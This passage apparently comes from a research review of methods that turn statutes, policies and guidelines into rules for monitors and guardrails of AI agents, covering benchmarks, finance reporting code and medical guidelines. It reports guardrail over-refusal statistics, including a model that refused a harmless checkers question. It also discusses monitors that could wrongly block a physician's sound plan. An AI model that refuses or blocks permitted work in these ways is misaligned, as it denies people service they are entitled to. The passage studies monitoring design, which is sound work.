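The researchers compared the extracted rules with lists that security engineers had written for two real applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for a human-resources agent and 19.4% for a security agent. No other model found more than 18% for either. These models are now old, and current ones would probably find more.

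The engineers asked for small changes to both sets of prompts and then deployed them. With these prompts, GPT-4o correctly classified 68% to 73% of the test inputs and outputs. The researchers consider this useful as a first filter, with people reviewing the ambiguous cases.

The effect of a missing rule depends on whether actions are forbidden or allowed by default. The human-resources agent may do only what its documents permit, so if the system misses a permission, the agent can do too little. The lender may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so if its monitor misses a prohibition, the monitor allows the forbidden action. A reviewer can easily overlook such a gap because the draft contains no incorrect text to notice.

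### From policies to tests

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy→Tests (P2T), a system that turns policy documents into structured records that other programs can use. It splits each document into paragraphs because single sentences often lost qualifications and overlapping passages produced duplicates. It then selects passages that seem to contain duties or prohibitions. For each rule, a language model fills in a form with fields for the people it binds, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that could prove compliance. A second model checks for faults, and a third makes the smallest repair that fixes them.

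P2T can also use a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The solver flags when one rule requires what another forbids in overlapping situations, which helps find missing exceptions. For the lender, it should flag the Article 17 rule that requires erasure and the section 8 rule that forbids it, unless somebody has included the exception for legal duties.

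The researchers compared P2T's rules with rules written by human annotators. In the table, "passages covered" is the share of the annotators' passages from which P2T produced at least one rule. A rule is "testable" if a model judged that somebody could check it and reach a clear pass or fail. The last column counts the testable rules that a program could check from the AI system's inputs and outputs.

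| Document | Rules | Passages covered | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 55% | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, voluntary) | 117 | 71% | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 76% | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 75.0% | 7 |

The system built by Datla and colleagues found many of the right passages, but the contents of its rules matched the annotators' much less well. The average similarity between their fields was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with the repair step reached 0.39, with 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. Datla and colleagues nevertheless write that the rules closely match strong human baselines. The scores partly depend on a language model's judgment of similarity, so different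 wording may account for some of the gap. A lender still couldn't adopt such rules without comparing each one with its source.

The researchers report that the system repeatedly weakens or drops qualifications, assigns a rule to the wrong people when the definition is in another section, and mishandles exceptions within exceptions. It can also blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". In a monitor, that could turn a regulator's recommendation into a prohibition.

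Converted rules helped in a small trial. The researchers gave an assistant three rules based on HIPAA, an American law that protects health data, and compared it with the same assistant without them. Over 60 prompts, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. For prompts that disguised a forbidden request, it fell from 58% to 8%. A language model judged the answers. The researchers had also chosen rules that a program can check from inputs and outputs, and most rules in the four documents can't be checked that way.

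Converting the documents into rules cost about $20 in total, while the researchers estimate that experienced annotators would need six to ten hours for HIPAA alone.

### Law as executable code

Kim, Kwack and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea turn each provision into a small program (*Code-as-Auditor*, 2026). The program contains a test of whether the provision applies, a test of whether the case complies, and the provision's effect on other provisions. It returns a violation only if the provision applies and the case doesn't comply. The effect can represent exceptions. For example, one paragraph of Article 15 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act creates an exception to the consent requirement in another.

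One model writes the code and another scores it from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether each condition is specific and whether the logic follows the article. They repeat this up to ten times. For each case, the system then divides every condition into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. Each answer can be true, false or "none", which means the file doesn't settle the question.

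The questions about time can reveal violations that a general reading misses. In one case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but didn't disclose this on its website until October 2021. A language model classified the agency as compliant because the information was public, but the code flagged a violation because people must be able to look up such information at any time.

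In the following test, GPT-5 wrote the rules and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, applied them. The Korean cases come from 406 published decisions by Korea's privacy regulator. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for naming the violated articles.

| Method | EU AI Act | GDPR | Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model without converted rules | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best earlier conversion method | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
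| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

On the Korean cases, Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations. That recall and the F1 score imply that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real. For the GDPR, about 52% were real. At that precision, a lender could use the reports to choose cases for human review but not to block actions automatically.

Converting regulations into rules helps a strong model little. On a telemarketing test, Code-as-Auditor scored 92.0% and GPT-5 without converted rules scored 90.7%. On an American tax test, the best model without converted rules came within 1.4 points of Code-as-Auditor. The small model scored below 45% on both tests without them, so the conversion is most useful to a lender that wants a cheap, fast monitor.

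More checking didn't always improve the code. The F1 score was lower after 14 rounds than after ten, by 12.7 points for the GDPR and 16.3 for the Korean law. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can confirm that the code is well formed but not that it preserves the statute's meaning. If both models misread "five years from the end of the calendar year" as "five years from the closing date", the program will run without errors but give the wrong date.

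### How much a program can enforce

If most rules need only simple checks, a lender could use ordinary programs for most of its monitoring. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the share of rules for AI agents that need only simple checks. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 61% contain no safety or security requirements and another 24% have only general goals, so 85% have no verifiable requirements.

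They then examined the policies for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 sentences that stated requirements for an agent.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 82% |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 94% |
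| Medical records | 57 | 60% |

Nearly all the enforceable requirements could be checked with simple methods, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on the ticket before a cancellation. Only five required checking the order of events or tracking the flow of information between tools. The unenforceable requirements mostly concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the steps of a conversation or common sense.

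Even with the full policy in their prompts, agents running without the checks broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the test. The checks made these violations impossible. Agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as they did without them. One likely reason is that a blocked agent received an error message explaining the problem and could try a permitted alternative.

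The 74% probably doesn't carry over to statutes as a whole. The airline and car policies concern a single agent with a known set of tools, so a requirement often corresponds to a field in a tool call. Statutes regulate whole organisations. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to operate a risk-management system, and a monitor can't tell from any single agent action whether a provider does. The 60% on the medical benchmark isn't evidence about real hospital rules either, because the benchmark had no policy of its own and the researchers used language models to write one.

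The P2T results also suggest that the share of checkable rules depends on the text. Models judged 85.7% of the HIPAA rules testable but only 33.3% of those from the AI Act. "Testable" is a looser standard than Hong and colleagues', because it allows evidence such as documents and logs that may exist only after the action. A program could check only 31 of the 77 HIPAA rules from inputs and outputs. A monitor can also read tool calls and customer files, so it could probably check more.

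Nobody seems to have measured what share of the duties in German banking law can be turned into programs. Retention periods, deadlines and reporting thresholds should convert well, because they depend on dates, amounts and record types. General duties of care and fairness will mostly need judgment from a model or a person. The lender should work out the share for each statute it uses and report which duties the programs don't cover.

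### Compiling rules once or fetching them each time

A monitor can convert the law into rules beforehand, which software engineers call compiling, and then reuse those rules. Or it can retrieve the text and interpret it again for every decision.

Rules compiled in advance are easier to inspect than a model's live interpretation of the regulations. The prompts for *ActGov* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, require the model to write reusable rules that compile into deterministic checks on structured facts. *PolicyLLM* criticises prompting and retrieval in its abstract for leaving no record of which rules applied to an output. Live interpretation is also less stable, since irrelevant passages can change a guardrail's verdict. But compiled rules go out of date, and they cover only the situations somebody expected.

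Misreadings are also easier to catch when the clause is compiled once. Suppose a model misreads a clause 5% of the time and the lender handles 1,000 deletion requests a year. If the monitor interprets the clause anew for each request, it makes about 50 mistakes a year. If it compiles the clause once, there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 1,000, which is also 50 on average. But a lawyer can review one compiled rule in minutes, and if that review catches four out of five misreadings, the expected number of mistakes falls to 10. To get the same reduction when the monitor interprets the clause for each request, the lawyer would have to review all 1,000 decisions.

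A third possibility is to let the model decide when to look up a rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They gave chatbots a search tool for 107 safety rules on subjects such as violence and privacy. They measured safety on harmful requests, and over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for a model with eight billion parameters:

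| Setting | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Search tool, without extra training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Trained on examples of reasoning with safety rules (STAR-1) | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Search tool, with training on when and how to use it | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Access to the rules made the untrained model safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. When the prompt always included retrieved rules, models tended to apply rules that didn't fit the request. A model trained on fixed examples refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it treated the question as possible harassment. The model trained to use the search tool looked up the rules, concluded that they didn't apply and gave advice on the game.

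Selective lookup was hard to train. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the model increasingly searched. When the researchers added a small penalty for searches on sensitive but harmless requests, the model stopped searching on those requests entirely in fewer than 50 training steps. The researchers obtained the results in the last row by giving more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer in each group of sampled answers.

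The study didn't test compiled rules or law, and the chatbot applied the rules to its own answers instead of monitoring another system. Selective lookup also suits general safety better than banking. A model can often recognise a violent request before it reads a rule about violence, but nothing in a request for erasure suggests a duty under the Money Laundering Act. A model that doesn't already know about the duty may not search for it.

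The lender can combine the methods. It can compile the rules for common or irreversible actions, have a lawyer confirm them and run them every time, without letting a model decide whether they are relevant. When an action matches no compiled rule, the monitor can retrieve the law and interpret it live. Since nobody has reviewed that interpretation, it should normally lead to a question or a warning, with a temporary hold if the action can't be undone. If the same legal question keeps coming up, the lender can compile the answer into a rule.

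### Testing a rulebook

A rule that blocks every deletion would pass any test that contained only forbidden deletions. The lender therefore needs pairs of cases, one permitted and one forbidden, that differ in only one relevant fact. ShieldAgent's test also matched each unsafe run with a safe one for the same task. The table below gives possible pairs for the retention rule, with 5 December 2026 as the as-of date unless the table gives another. "Permitted" means only that this particular rule doesn't forbid the action.

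| Fact that changes | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Year the account closed | Delete the passport copy; account closed on 30 December 2020 | Delete the passport copy; account closed on 4 January 2021 |
| Date of the deletion, for an account closed in 2021 | 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| Kind of record, for an open account | Delete the newsletter preferences | Delete the passport copy |
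| Kind of action, for an open account | Stop using the customer's address for advertising | Delete the address from the identification record |

The first pair would reveal the common mistake of counting five years from the closing date. A rule that did this would allow both deletions, because five years from 4 January 2021 ended in January 2026. Under Section 8, the five years start at the end of 2021, so the lender has to keep the second customer's copy until the end of 2026. The tests should also include a file with no closing date, to which the monitor should respond with a question.

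Language models can help write test cases. P2T writes harmless and adversarial prompts for rules that a program can check from inputs and outputs. *Inverting the Shield*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes POLARIS, a system that translates a policy into formal logic and builds a graph of how its rules connect. It then follows paths through the graph to find combinations that break the policy, and writes a test question for each. These tests covered more of the policy than tests from earlier methods, and each remains linked to the rule behind it.

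The model that wrote a rule shouldn't also decide the correct answers to the rule's tests. If it misread the starting date, it will probably make the same mistake in the answers, and the rule will pass. A lawyer should work out the answers from the statute without seeing the rule. For difficult rules, the lender should use two lawyers, because even careful readers disagree. The annotators in the P2T study agreed well on which passages contained rules but less well on who had to follow each rule.

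The lender can also check its test cases by removing a condition from the rule and rerunning them. If every case still has the expected result, no case covers that condition.

The monitor's error rate in daily use can't be estimated from cases written to test it, so the lawyer has to check a random sample of real decisions. If 30 decisions contain no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 300 decisions contain none, it is probably below 1%.

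Finally, each rule needs a link to the sentence it came from, so that a reviewer can compare the two and a program can list the affected rules when the sentence changes. The lender should also go through the statute and note for each sentence which rule covers it or why none does. In section 8, the five-year period leads to the retention rule and the ten-year limit to the scheduled task. The reference to longer periods in other laws should lead to further rules, such as one for the German Commercial Code. If no rule covers that reference, the monitor could allow the deletion of a document that the lender still has to keep for its accounts.

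## What automated compliance in finance has shown

Banks already use code to apply one kind of rule, the duty to report derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose the German lender signs a swap that fixes the interest it pays on its own borrowing. The EU's derivatives regulation, EMIR, requires the swap to be reported to a trade repository, a company that stores such reports for regulators. The report has about 200 fields, including the parties, amount, dates and interest rate.

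### How firms turn reporting rules into code

Firms traditionally interpreted each reporting rule separately and wrote their own software for it. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, offers shared code instead, under the name Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR). ISDA (2025) describes how it works in *Industry Perspectives on the ISDA DRR*, a report written with the consultancy Capgemini from interviews with firms:

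1. Working groups of banks, asset managers and trade repositories read a reporting rule and agree on one interpretation.
2. Developers write that interpretation as open code, using the Common Domain Model, a shared standard for describing trades and what happens to them.
3. Each firm maps its own trade records to the model.
4. The firm's lawyers sign off on the interpretation, and its compliance staff look for points where the firm reads the rule differently.
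5. The code produces the report and checks it against built-in validation rules.
6. The firm's own system sends the report to the repository, which accepts or rejects it.

DRR doesn't determine whether a firm has to report a trade, so every firm interviewed had to write its own logic for which of its legal entities, products and countries fall under the rules. ISDA's news page *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)* lists an autumn 2026 request for proposals for a trade-eligibility tool, so the industry is still working on this part. The lender's monitor has a similar problem when it determines whether American credit rules apply to a customer in Los Angeles.

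The first version of DRR appeared in November 2022 and covered American rules. According to ISDA, the code now covers eight sets of rules, in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the United States, and ISDA has committed to covering 14 sets in nine jurisdictions. In November 2025, four firms were using DRR, including JP Morgan and BNP Paribas, and 15 others were testing it. ISDA has since announced that the London Stock Exchange Group built DRR into its TradeAgent platform (ISDA, 2026) and that the bank Natixis CIB adopted it (ISDA, 2026).

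Firms took 12 to 21 months on average to complete their first implementation, depending on how they connected the code to their systems. Adding another jurisdiction typically took less than three months, and one firm reused 92% of its existing DRR code for Canada. Much of the initial work was training staff and mapping the firm's data to the model. A monitor would also need a bank's data to be mapped before it could apply a rule to the bank's records.

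### What an acceptance rate measures

One bank in the interviews reported that the repository accepted 100% of its reports under Singapore's rules during the launch period. Another reported a 98.2% acceptance rate under the EU's revised EMIR rules. ISDA says these rates were notably higher than in earlier implementations, but doesn't give the earlier rates or the number of reports. The figures come from two adopters, so they may not be typical.

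A repository accepts a report if the format is right and the values pass its validation rules. For example, it can reject a report in which the contract ends before it begins. But it can accept a report that gives the amount as €10 million when the real amount is €100 million, because both are valid amounts.

The acceptance rate also leaves out trades the firm never reported. Suppose a firm has 1,000 reportable trades and wrongly treats 50 as exempt. If the repository accepts the other 950, the rate is 100%, although 5% of the trades are missing. Each firm writes its own eligibility logic, and an error of this kind in it would not lower the rate.

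Acceptance also does not prove that the committee read the rule correctly. EU rules generally require both parties to a trade to report it, and differences between the two reports can reveal mistakes. If both parties run the same code, any misinterpretation in it will affect both reports, so they will match. Comparing them can still catch data errors, such as a mistyped amount.

Some firms keep their old software and run DRR beside it as a check. When the two reports differ, staff investigate whether the old software contains an error or a misreading of the rule. This works because the two systems are based on separate interpretations of the rule. A lender could check a monitor's provisional rules the same way.

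### AI agents for updating and explaining the code

Even reporting rules with fixed fields can be ambiguous. *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework* (Clancy, 2025) describes complaints made at an event held by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, about duplicate and ambiguous requirements. The rules also keep changing, and each change requires more interpreting and coding. ESMA now plans to merge three reporting regimes, and critics expect little benefit, according to *Report once* (Wilkes, 2026).

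ISDA (2026) is developing AI agents to convert rule changes into DRR code, explain past coding decisions, and extend the Common Domain Model from plain-language instructions. In *A Financial Markets Revolution*, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2026), describes the conversion agent as a "translator" that will review new requirements and help convert them into code.

The explaining agent, the DRR Tracer Agent, came out in October 2026. A user can pick any field in a DRR report and see why the code fills it in as it does. Srinivasan (2026), in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*, reports that the agent links coding decisions to the regulatory requirements and to the industry discussions behind them. A reviewer can therefore see which reading the committee chose and why, which a link from a rule to its source sentence would not show. A monitor that writes its own rules has no such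 discussions to link to, but it could at least store the alternative readings it considered.

ISDA doesn't appear to have published error rates for any of these agents. The production results above come from code based on an interpretation that people had agreed on, so they don't show how well an AI system interprets a new rule.

### Rules that regulators publish as code

A regulator can remove some of the doubt about whether code interprets a rule correctly by checking the code. ISDA reports that the Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the DRR code for Canada's current technical manual and working with ISDA to code the next update. They aim to finish in time for user testing, which they expect to begin in mid-April 2027. In South Africa, Strate, the only licensed repository for the country's forthcoming derivatives reporting, plans to publish the reporting rules as DRR code before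 reporting starts.

Earlier projects by regulators were mostly experiments. Between 2018 and 2020, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England ran pilots with banks to turn sample reporting rules into code. In 2022, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements completed Project Ellipse, a prototype for supervisors. The same year FINRA, which regulates American brokers, published a machine-readable version of some of its most-viewed rules. It labels the rules by subject and other features, which helps software find them, but a program can't run the labels as checks.

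### Comparing new rules with a bank's policies

Many financial rules require a firm to have suitable policies rather than fill in a form. Compliance staff have to find what they call gaps, where a new rule makes a policy inadequate. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) automated this search for three frameworks: the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the EU's MiFID II rules on investment services, and the international Basel III standards for banks.

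The system extracts each duty from a regulation, including who must do what and under which conditions. It classifies the sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation, and follows cross-references through a graph of 12,847 provisions. It then compares the duty with the firm's policy clauses and reports compliance, a partial gap or a full gap.

On 423 pairs of duties and policies from one financial institution, the system reached an F1 score of 87.7 out of 100, compared with 84.2 for GPT-4o with a similar search but without the graph. When the researchers ran every step on 150 new documents, the score fell to 83.4, because mistakes in extracting duties carried over into the comparison. They examined 100 extraction errors and found three main causes:

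- The system marked the wrong beginning or end of a long phrase (34%).
- It failed to follow a reference to another document (28%).
- It misjudged whether hedged wording created a duty (19%).

The system also missed 17 full gaps, most often because the duty was only implied or depended on a chain of references. The source text supported 97.1% of the system's outputs for duties without cross-references, but only 84.6% for duties with three or more. The German retention rule is one of the harder kind because it refers to other laws.

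Guo and colleagues also report a trial at a financial institution from October 2025 to January 2026, which came closer to daily use than the other research results. The system ran alongside the institution's manual process, and analysts reviewed all its output. It processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps, of which the analysts confirmed 1,127, or 90.7%. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, which gives an estimated recall of 96.0%.

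That estimate leaves out gaps that both processes missed. The system found 24 confirmed gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, so both had found the other 1,103. With the formula for two independent searches, the estimated number that both missed is

24 × 47 / 1,103 ≈ 1

The true number may be higher, since the researchers warn that the system and the manual process could share blind spots. Some of their other figures also don't fit together well. They estimate 3.7 false alerts a day at the trial's setting, but 116 unconfirmed flags in four months is about one a day.

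Analysts needed 15 minutes per update with the system and 47 without it. The institution still paid 7% more per month than for the manual process alone, because people reviewed every output. The researchers project savings of 26% and later 55% if the institution reviews fewer low-severity findings, but they haven't tested the system with less review. Early in the trial, 34% of analysts accepted its outputs without checking them independently. Weekly exercises and a clearer display of the system's confidence reduced this to 12%. A lender that asks employees to confirm provisional rules should expect some of them to do so without checking.

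The system also depends on the deployer having policies. If it compared banking law with the lender's one-sentence instruction, it would presumably report a full gap for nearly every duty. The report would show which duties the instruction doesn't mention, but not how the lender wants to meet them.

### Translating financial rules into programs

General methods for extracting rules also work less well when the rules are financial and the model has to write the whole program. In *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from 361 Beijing Stock Exchange regulations. Experts divided the text into 1,159 small units, each with a subject, a condition, a requirement and any context, and marked how the units relate. The test has 307 coding tasks based on these units. In most tasks the model only fills in one or two missing lines, but in the hardest it must write a complete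 program.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with one worked example in the prompt. Each figure is the percentage of programs that passed all tests on the first attempt.

| What the model received | All tasks | One or two missing lines | Three missing lines | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulation's text | 52.3 | 66.4 | 46.8 | 0.6 |
| Units and relations marked by experts | 61.0 | 70.2 | 47.4 | 34.1 |
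| Expert units and relations, with written reasoning | 78.1 | 85.0 | 62.4 | 62.1 |

The model scored 52.3% overall but failed almost completely on the tasks that most resemble a monitor's work. A monitor has to write the whole program without the units marked for it. When given the experts' structure and reasoning, the same model wrote a correct program 62% of the time, so much of the difficulty is in working out the rule's logic before writing any code. Larger current models would probably do better from the raw text.

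Models also had trouble producing the structure themselves. The best score for finding where each unit begins and ends was 49%. Li and colleagues attribute 45% of the failures in their full system to this earlier stage, especially to wrong relations between units. In preliminary tests with larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied a condition about one event to all later periods, and Qwen3-235B wrote checks for data fields that didn't exist. Gemini's mistake could produce wrong verdicts for years, while a lender would easily catch Qwen's because the program would fail when it ran.

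The test leaves out highly exceptional provisions and regulations so ambiguous that no expert opinion was available. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the rules a monitor would most need help with.

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, divided the work between a language model and a solver. They used 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. The model translates the relevant statutes into a set of constraints L and the facts of the case into another set F. The solver first checks that L doesn't contradict itself. It then looks for a situation that satisfies

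L ∪ F ∪ {no penalty}

If none exists, the facts break the law as the model has translated it. The solver can then search for the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty. In one case, an insurer had too little capital and had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver found that changing one fact, whether the insurer had carried out the plan, would remove the penalty.

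The model's first translation was correct in 75 of the 87 cases, or 86.2%, according to a manual review. Common mistakes included leaving out affected clients, failing to set a fine to zero when no penalty applied, and writing constraints that contradicted each other.

The study also reports that the solver was 100% accurate at finding changes that make a case lawful, compared with 33.3% for a language model alone. But the researchers used the solver's own output as the correct answer, so the 100% doesn't show that the changes would satisfy a regulator. The comparison is more informative about the language model, which wrongly reported 50 of 63 solvable cases as having no lawful solution.

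All 87 cases had already ended in a penalty. When the solver found no violation, the system revised the constraints until the solver found one. This helps reproduce known decisions but can't show how often the system would flag a firm that had done nothing wrong. The regulator's notices also described the facts and named provisions the firm had broken, whereas the lender's monitor starts with a deletion request and has to find both the law and the relevant facts.

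### Answering questions from a rulebook

A monitor could also leave the law as text and query it. ObliQA is a set of questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Deußer, Pillai and colleagues used it to test small models that a bank can run on its own computers, since many banks can't send confidential questions to an outside provider.

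In the published version of the test, some of the training and test questions came from the same documents, so a search model could have seen the right passages during training. The researchers first had to fix this by splitting the 40 documents again so that none appeared in both the training and test sets.

They then trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reconstruct a partly hidden claim from a passage that supports it. In the second, it learned to rank the right passage for a question above the passages for other questions. They then combined its scores with those of BM25, the word-matching method. The table shows the share of relevant passages among the first ten results.

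| Search method | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT without further training | 25.6% |
| After the first stage | 49.5% |
| After the second stage | 73.2% |
| Combined with BM25 | 77.4% |
| BM25 alone | 67.8% |
| E5-large-v2, a larger general search model | 75.8% |

Training on financial rules helped a great deal, but the best method still missed more than a fifth of the relevant passages in a collection of only 40 documents. It barely beat a general model without that training, so a lender that can't afford the training could start with an existing search model.

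The answers were harder to judge. The researchers used an automatic score called RePASs:

score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, C how far the answer contradicts them, and O the share of obligations in the passages that the answer covers. To find out how much retrieval contributed, they also tested models without any passages. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

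| Setting | Support (E) | Contradiction (C) | Obligations covered (O) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| With passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |

The scores are almost equal, although the answers written without passages misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. Those answers scored well because vague statements rarely contradict anything, which offset most of the points lost for missing obligations. The model without passages also answered somewhat fewer questions, but Deußer and colleagues consider the difference too small to explain the result. A developer who relied on this score might conclude that a monitor hardly needs to look up the law.

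Further training on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks raised the scores of all three models that the researchers could adapt. On questions about Australian case law, however, two of the three did worse than before the training. A monitor for a lender operating in Germany and California may therefore need separate tests for each jurisdiction, even if it uses the same model for both.

### Reporting duties and duties of conduct

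Automated derivatives reporting is in production use partly because the rules require specific values in specific fields. A committee decides beforehand how to interpret ambiguous rules, and the repository rejects badly formed reports. By contrast, a conduct rule in MiFID II requires investment firms to act "honestly, fairly and professionally" in their clients' best interests, and no field in a trade record shows whether an adviser did so.

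ComplianceNLP covers MiFID II, but it checks whether a firm's written policies address the rules, not whether an employee or an AI agent follows them. Researchers tested the other three systems on collections of past cases, coding tasks or questions. Poly-Guard's finance scores also come from a benchmark. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue that a bank shouldn't approve a system on such scores alone. They work at the financial consultancy Prometeia and draw on its experience validating AI systems for banks, but report no experiment of their own.

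They argue that a benchmark usually tests one model or task, while a deployed system also searches documents, calls tools and decides when to involve a person. An average score can hide a rare but severe failure. Replacing the model can also invalidate earlier tests, because a new model may score higher yet differ in when it refuses, how it cites or how it uses tools. They recommend treating a model replacement like any other controlled change and retesting accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. For the lender, that would include rerunning the paired deletion cases whenever the monitor's supplier updates the model.

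The lender's retention rule is more like a reporting rule than a conduct rule, but the monitor would still lack much of what the firms with production systems had.

| What firms using DRR have | What the monitor has | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretation agreed by a committee | One model's interpretation | Regulator's guidance, or a second interpretation made separately |
| Staff who map the firm's data to the code | Database fields with unexplained names | The lender confirms the meaning of each field that a rule uses |
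| Eligibility logic written by the firm | A guess about which laws apply | Questions to the lender about its offices and licences |
| Sign-off by the firm's lawyers | Nobody's approval | Provisional status until a lawyer confirms the rule |
| Rejection of badly formed reports | Little feedback unless somebody complains | A lawyer's review of randomly chosen decisions |

A second model is the cheapest substitute for a committee, but its value depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads 5% of clauses. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of clauses, which go to a lawyer, and both are wrong on only 0.25%. If they share half their mistakes, they disagree on 5% and misread another 2.5% in the same way, so those errors pass unnoticed. Among 200 clauses, that is an average of five wrong rules, compared with at most 0.5 if the mistakes are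 independent. A lawyer should therefore also check some of the clauses on which the models agree, starting with those that permit an irreversible action such as a deletion.

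## What guidelines and compliance checks in medicine have shown

Medicine, like banking, has binding rules, but most of the text on how to treat patients is professional advice. Suppose a US clinic deploys an agent to answer patients' refill requests and send the orders to pharmacies, and its only instruction is "handle refill requests". A monitor that searched for rules that apply to the agent would find both laws and advice, often in equally firm language.

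### Binding rules and clinical advice

| Text | Whom it binds | Meaning for the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US law on health data | Most healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | It may share a patient's data only for permitted purposes |
| Prescribing law | Anyone who prescribes or dispenses | A licensed prescriber has to authorise each refill |
| Medical-device law | Mainly companies that make devices, including some software | The agent or its monitor may itself count as a device |
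| Drug label | The manufacturer, in its marketing | A doctor may prescribe the drug for other uses |
| Clinical practice guideline | Nobody by itself | A doctor may depart from it for a good reason |

A monitor can easily misclassify a drug label because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that medical AI relies too much on such texts and too little on what happened to real patients. They explain that a label legally limits how the manufacturer may market the drug. Several courts have held that the label isn't the standard of care, and in some fields 30% to 80% of medication use falls outside it.

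A clinical practice guideline is a consensus statement from a professional society, a health authority or an international body. Kaul and Khurshid write that guidelines don't bind doctors professionally or legally. Following one can help a doctor defend a malpractice claim, but departing from one isn't malpractice in itself. A hospital can make a guideline binding on its staff by adopting it as policy, so the monitor should ask the deployer whether it has done so.

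### Advice enforced as a prohibition

One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, from a published case report, is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had swollen feet and often missed her medicines. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She treated it with furosemide, which makes the body shed fluid, but the drug was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide, and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling.

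The researchers gave the case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from guidelines and other medical literature. Its answer, which was explicitly guideline-directed, recommended a higher dose of furosemide and two more kinds of drug. It missed the connection between the drugs, as did two versions of ChatGPT for medical use.

If a monitor had turned the same advice into a prohibition on lowering furosemide, it would have blocked the physician's plan. A reviewer might have missed the error in the log, because the monitor would have cited a real guideline for a condition the patient had. Critics of guideline-based AI selected this single successful case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

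Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which about 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. A monitor that objected to every departure from guidelines would object to about 40% to 45% of decisions. Some departures reflect good judgment and others are mistakes, and a monitor can't tell which are which just by comparing the decision with the guideline.

Many departures are also omissions, which a guardrail can't block. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 invented cases. A language model compared the plans with *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Only 50.5% of the plans matched it, largely because physicians had left out tests, treatments or safety checks. After the physicians saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise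 their plans, 70.0% matched, while 3.0% got a lower rating. The scores measure agreement with the reference work, not patients' recovery, but they suggest that showing physicians advice can correct errors a guardrail would miss.

A monitor should therefore show the guideline's advice before the decision and record the reason if the clinician departs from it.

### Guidelines that contradict each other

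Different medical societies usually write the guidelines for different diseases, but many patients have more than one disease. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, searched for contradictions in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart and kidney disease.

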